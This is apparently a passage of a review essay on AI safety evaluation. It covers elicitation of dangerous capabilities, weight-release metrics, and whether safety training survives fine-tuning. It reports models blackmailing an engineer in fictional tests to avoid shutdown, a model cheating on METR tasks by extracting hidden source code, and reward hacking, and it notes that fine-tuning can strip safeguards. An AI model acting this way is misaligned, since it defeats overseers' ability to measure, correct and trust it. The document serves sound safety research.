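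For some of the most serious risks, the judgment that a model lacks a dangerous capability is based on weaknesses that testers observed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says that the model can help make known chemical and biological weapons but doesn't reach CB-2, the threshold for novel ones. One reason is that it has several of the same weaknesses as an earlier model, which "limit its ability to substitute for scarce human expertise". Whether this reasoning holds depends on how easily someone could fix those weaknesses.

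### Failures that are easy to fix

METR's (2024) example guidelines for testing models sort failures by how readily they could be fixed. A failure is "spurious" if a small amount of training or a bug fix would remove it everywhere, such as when a program cuts off the instructions or the model submits an answer without checking it. METR advises testers to fix these failures or count the attempts as successes. A failure is "real" if it has no obvious fix, such as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. METR advises testers to try to remove real failures on a set of practice tasks and accept those that remain on the final test. Other failures have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others, and testers may handle these either way. METR described its advice as informed guesses and had not tested whether the categories behave as it expected.

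*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (thezvi) quotes results from an Anthropic trial in which teams of experts used Claude Mythos 5.2 on demanding biology problems. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model judged the novelty of ideas poorly, and teams also had trouble with the product and its tools. The tool problems are spurious in METR's sense, so the trial may have understated what the model could do.

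METR lists poor calibration among the real failures, but even a real failure can be easy to fix. For example, Park, Meyerson and colleagues improved a small model's judgment of its own knowledge by fine-tuning it. A more informative trial would fine-tune the model on judging novelty and then repeat the exercise.

thezvi agrees with Anthropic's verdict on CB-2 but wants to know what score would have changed it. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, the policy that the company adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on thresholds that a model simply passes or fails. An overall judgment can take in more evidence, but unless the developer says in advance what would count against it, outsiders can't tell whether the evidence could have refuted it.

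### What a developer should report

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, warns in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that without systematic elicitation, testers may badly underestimate what models can do. It cites research in which better prompts, tools and similar methods improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have. AISI reports failed methods as well as successful ones, and uses elicitation experiments to relate a model's abilities to the skills and resources of different kinds of attackers.

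A single score can hide how much the verdict depends on the tester's choices. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11 hours |
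| Discard them | 71 hours (95% interval: 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

An attempt in which the model cheats doesn't show whether it could have done the work honestly, so METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. METR discloses this in its post, and also that OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) likewise says that the model does not reach the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which is a lower bar than the one METR considered.

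For a claim that a model can't do something dangerous, the developer should therefore add to the earlier list the adversary it has in mind, the threshold it chose before testing, the staff time and computing it spent on each method, and the curve of performance against those resources. METR also recommends explaining every failed run on the final test and declaring that the testers know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Another team can then try to get a better result.

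For model B, a report might read: "We set the threshold at 50% before testing. The helpful-only version scored 8% with our best prompts. Fine-tuning on 30, 300 and 3,000 expert-written examples raised the score to 9%, 14% and 31%. Four people spent six weeks on elicitation, and two other methods did not help. Scores on a control skill that the model certainly lacked followed a similar curve. We conclude that an attacker with fewer than 3,000 such examples is unlikely to reach the threshold with current methods."

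### Releasing the weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune the model, so how hard it is to elicit a dangerous ability matters more. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest judging such a release by measuring I, the information a model holds about a task, for an unsafe task. I is the number of bits by which the weights shorten the shortest program for the task, so if I is small, the release doesn't make the task much easier. Suppose the shortest program takes 10 million bits without the weights. The weights contribute almost nothing if it takes 9.9 million bits with them, and nearly everything if it takes 5,000.

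The proposal measures what the release adds, so a model can add little whatever its score on a test of dangerous capabilities. Repeating short instructions that are already public would add almost no bits.

Better methods won't make I computable, because no procedure can find the shortest program for every task. To show that I is small, a developer needs an upper bound on the length without the weights and a lower bound on the length with them, but searching for programs gives only upper bounds. The difference between two upper bounds could be too high or too low. The length without the weights is also very hard to estimate, as it was for grade-school math. A developer can still prove that I is small if a short program does the dangerous task without any model, because the weights can't save more bits than that program contains.

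Even an exact value would leave practical questions open. The definition requires a score on the dangerous task, but testers can usually run only a safer substitute. A program's length also doesn't show how easily an attacker could find it or obtain the information it contains. The comparison with having no model is also less relevant if capable open models are already available. A developer could instead apply the same search to the best existing open model and to the new one, then compare the program lengths. This would prove nothing about the shortest possible programs, but it would show whether the new weights let known methods find shorter ones.

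Test results can also go out of date as post-training improves. METR (2024) advises adding a safety margin for later improvements, including those made by outsiders with stolen weights. Redwood Research recommends repeated testing, which works as long as the weights stay on the developer's servers and the developer can respond to a bad result. After an open release, the developer can repeat the tests but can't withdraw the model, so the margin has to cover methods that nobody has invented yet.

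## Judging the claim that a model has been made safe

A developer that can't show its model lacks a dangerous ability may still claim that safety training has made the model unlikely to use it. Critics often attack this claim with an argument built on the idea that post-training only elicits:

1. Post-training only reweights responses that the base model could already give.
2. A base model trained on web text can already produce both good and bad conduct.
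3. Safety training therefore leaves the bad conduct within reach and only makes it rarer.
4. Further training can make it common again.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) write in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that current alignment methods make only superficial changes, and that models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining.

### What reweighting can achieve

Step 1 is exactly true only of an idealized training run with a KL penalty. Li and Liu limit their reweighting account to updates that stay close to the reference model, but fine-tuning on demonstrations and many recent reinforcement learning recipes have no such penalty. Step 1 is still well supported as a rough description of light safety training. Some base models refuse harmful requests before any safety training, and in several models safety training mainly changed the first few tokens of a reply.

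Even an ideal reweighting can make harmful replies extremely rare. Suppose a base model gives a harmful reply to some request 10% of the time, and a harmful reply earns one point less reward than a harmless one. With β at 0.1, the reweighted model gives the harmful reply about once in 200,000 times. With β at 0.05, it does so about once in 4 billion times, and no user is likely to see it.

But the formula applies to each prompt separately, so it gives no assurance about prompts that training didn't cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such a gap. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all of the harmlessness training consisted of chats without tools. In fictional tests where the models worked as agents, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues think that in situations its safety training missed,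 a model falls back on its pretraining and acts as it would expect an AI in a dramatic story to act. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

Step 2 holds for lying, threats and other conduct that takes no special knowledge. Emergent misalignment is good evidence for this, since models fine-tuned only on narrow bad examples began to behave maliciously in general. Step 2 can fail for harm that depends on specialist facts, because developers can keep those facts out of the pretraining data.

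Step 3 is correct that the model can still produce harmful replies, but critics are wrong to conclude that it is no safer, because it now produces them less often. How much the lower rate matters depends on who chooses the prompts. If a harmful reply occurs once in a million ordinary conversations, a service with ten million conversations a day will produce about ten a day. An attacker who finds a prompt that produces one in every ten tries has hardly been slowed down.

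### How well safety training survives later training

Step 4 is well established as a claim about what is possible. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that people with a model's weights can consistently undo existing safeguards within several hundred fine-tuning steps, and that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken them too.

Ji and colleagues offer a theory of why this is so easy. They treat a language model as a program that compresses all its training data together. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data, and D₃ a still smaller set used for later fine-tuning. Under their assumptions, as D₃ grows,

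loss of fit to D₂ ≈ (|D₁| / |D₂|) × loss of fit to D₁

up to a constant factor. If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, later fine-tuning damages the alignment about 10,000 times as fast as it damages what the model learned in pretraining. They compare this to two springs in series, where the weaker spring stretches more. In their experiments, performance fell quickly under further fine-tuning and then leveled off near the pretrained model's behavior. The effect grew with the size of the model and the amount of pretraining data.

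In the theorem, each dataset's influence is proportional to its size, as if the model learned from all of them at once. But developers train in stages, and a token from the last stage may well have more influence than one from the first.

Ji and colleagues also argue that the more deeply a model is aligned, the faster it returns to its pretrained behavior. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), their evidence is that models trained on more good examples started out better but got worse faster when fine-tuned on bad ones. This is weak evidence of a restoring force, because if the models end up at the same level, the one that started out better must decline more.

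De la Fuente and Conmy found a contrary result in July 2026. They tested two published versions of the open model Qwen3-32B from work on Model-Spec Midtraining by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026). Both versions had trained on responses written by Claude that applied a philosophy of impermanence meant to reduce self-interested misbehavior. One had first trained on synthetic documents about that philosophy. De la Fuente and Conmy fine-tuned both versions on harmless, unrelated examples, then measured how often the models misbehaved in scenarios involving murder and exfiltration.

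At its worst point, the version trained only on responses had lost 88% of its improvement over the base model, while the version given additional alignment training on documents had lost 39%. Each version was run only once, and the later training was harmless, so a deliberate attack might give a different result.

### Filtering and adding pretraining data

If pretraining determines what later training can bring back, developers can try to change the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out biology with both peaceful and dangerous uses, using relatively harmless knowledge as a stand-in for the dangerous kind. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

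The filtered models knew much less of the target biology and were no worse at other subjects. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on related text, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. The earlier distinction between latent and absent abilities would predict this. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many, and expect the shortage of good data to be the bigger obstacle to relearning. The stand-in datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

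Filtering did not stop a model from using the information when it was in the prompt. A safeguard added after pretraining helped with this, but no combination of defenses withstood every attack the team tried.

O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering pretraining data works as well for preventing harmful behavior as it does for removing scientific knowledge. Two other groups had filtered out toxic and harmful text and found that the resulting models, after safety training, were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, whereas a model can be toxic or willing to help with harm without any precise knowledge.

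The alternative is to add examples of good conduct. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models whose training data differed only in its material about AI. One was trained on ordinary web data, and another on the same data with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary data plus synthetic stories, articles and papers, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved well for one model and badly for the other. Each model then answered thousands of questions that described a scenario and offered one aligned and one misaligned option. The questions came in two sets, and the synthetic documents covered situations from only the first.

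| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, first set | Misaligned choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned option half the time, so rates of 45% and 51% are weak evidence that the models expected AIs to misbehave. The fall to 9% shows a clear preference for the aligned option, and that preference carried over to situations the documents had not covered.

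All four models then received the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. The extra documents lowered the average score on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 points and did not protect the model from emergent misalignment.

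In the base models, adding 500 million synthetic tokens in the last 1% of training had a larger effect than spreading about ten times as many throughout training, so timing mattered more than volume. This is evidence against the assumption by Ji and colleagues that a dataset's influence depends on its size.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Tice and colleagues had not used. The researchers trained copies of a model similar to o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the same good or bad documents, then applied reinforcement learning on math, code and reasoning, with no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. On most tests of ordinary chat, the copy trained on bad documents did about as well as the copy trained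 on good ones, and both did at least as well as a copy trained on neither. On agentic tests, the three averages did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that good and bad documents alike may simply make alignment more salient to a model. They tried only one kind of document and one amount, so the effects of other data might last longer.

### Teaching reasons and habits

Many people who think safety training can go deeper than step 3 suggests point to how far some of it generalizes. Kutasov and colleagues measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 took the bait in three tests that offered it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then fine-tuned it on different data:

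| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned behavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI doesn't take the bait | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also reasons about its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of these | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data worked as well as 28 times as much data modeled on the tests, even though it only showed the AI advising a user who faced the dilemma. Much of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

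Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good conduct can work better than demonstrating the conduct alone. However, the rewriting may have improved the responses in other ways. In De la Fuente and Conmy's boxing experiment, even a neutral sentence made a habit spread to new subjects. They also trained a small model to argue against being shut down. The trait was strongest when the training responses explained why the model's survival mattered, so explaining the reasons can strengthen bad habits as well as good ones.

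By the definitions used here, the change in Claude Sonnet 4 was still elicitation, since the model already behaved well in 78% of the tests. But it was not shallow, because training on chats about other people's dilemmas changed what the model did when it acted alone.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer an explanation that fits both facts. On their account, a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and post-training "elicits and refines" one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what kind of character would reply that way, so what the model learns in one setting carries over to others. That would explain why most of the broad misalignment disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented insecure code as course material. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely their account explains what AI assistants do.

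Reinforcement learning can also spread good behavior. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) mixed a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction into an otherwise ordinary run at OpenAI. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks of alignment and benefit to users than a model trained with the same computing power. Even when the trait data covered only health, the model improved on tests of deception and reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the intended task.

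After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, this model also kept much more of its good conduct outside medicine than a comparison model did. But the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so the trait data may not explain the difference. In OpenAI's midtraining experiment, scores on nearly all the chat tests rose during reinforcement learning that included no safety training. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet separated the effect of the trait data from that of reinforcement learning.

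The evidence on whether alignment training survives reinforcement learning is also mixed, because the studies used different kinds of reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on documents about the constitution still helped after reinforcement learning, but their environments rewarded harmlessness, which pushed the model in the same direction. OpenAI's training rewarded only correct answers, and the effect of the documents mostly disappeared.

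### What people conclude about safeguards

Behavioral tests deserve less trust when a model has been trained on similar scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues found that such training lowered the rate of misalignment on the tests but not on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers warn that this training makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. A good score is better evidence of safety when the test scenarios differ from everything in training.

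O'Brien and colleagues cite several groups who argue that a model's resistance to tampering would be strong evidence that it lacks a harmful ability. Tampering is a sensible way to test for an ability, but a poor way to test for a tendency such as lying, because retraining a model until it lies shows only that it can be made to lie.

Others want developers to give more weight to pretraining data. Tice and colleagues recommend that developers pretrain for alignment as well as capabilities, and Marks and colleagues suggest adding good AI characters to training data. The evidence for changing pretraining data is stronger when the goal is to remove specialist knowledge than when it is to shape conduct, because little of the effect on conduct remained in OpenAI's experiment.

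O'Brien and colleagues also recommend safeguards outside the model. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor requests and replies, or give a filtered model access to a database of sensitive knowledge only when it serves trusted users. Nobody can enforce such controls on a downloaded copy, so O'Brien and colleagues expect that managing the risks of open models will take more than built-in safeguards. This conclusion holds whether a model's good conduct was elicited or taught, because someone with the weights can retrain the model either way.

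### When a check of the base model is not enough

The elicitation view is reassuring in one respect, because if post-training added nothing, a thorough study of the base model would reveal everything the final model might do. But that study can miss the most important behaviors if large-scale reinforcement learning teaches the model new ones.

In announcing its *persona selection model*, Anthropic notes that post-training grew substantially in scale during 2025. It worries that longer and more intensive post-training will make AIs less like the characters that models learn in pretraining. It also asks whether post-training gives AIs goals of their own, beyond those of any character they simulate. Nobody has shown that this happens, but we could learn little about such goals from evidence about the base model's characters.

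A base model may produce a behavior too rarely for a check to find it. Suppose it tries one way of cheating a checker once in a million attempts. A tester who samples 10,000 responses has a 99% chance of never seeing it. A training run with 5.3 million attempts, the number calculated for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, would produce it about five times, and each success would earn a reward. To a tester who takes only 10,000 samples, training would appear to have taught the model to cheat.

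Safety training may not prevent a model from learning to reward hack. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods would not reduce this risk in environments that encourage reward hacking. Developers therefore need to test the final model and examine its highest-scoring responses during training, when a new way of cheating first earns reward.
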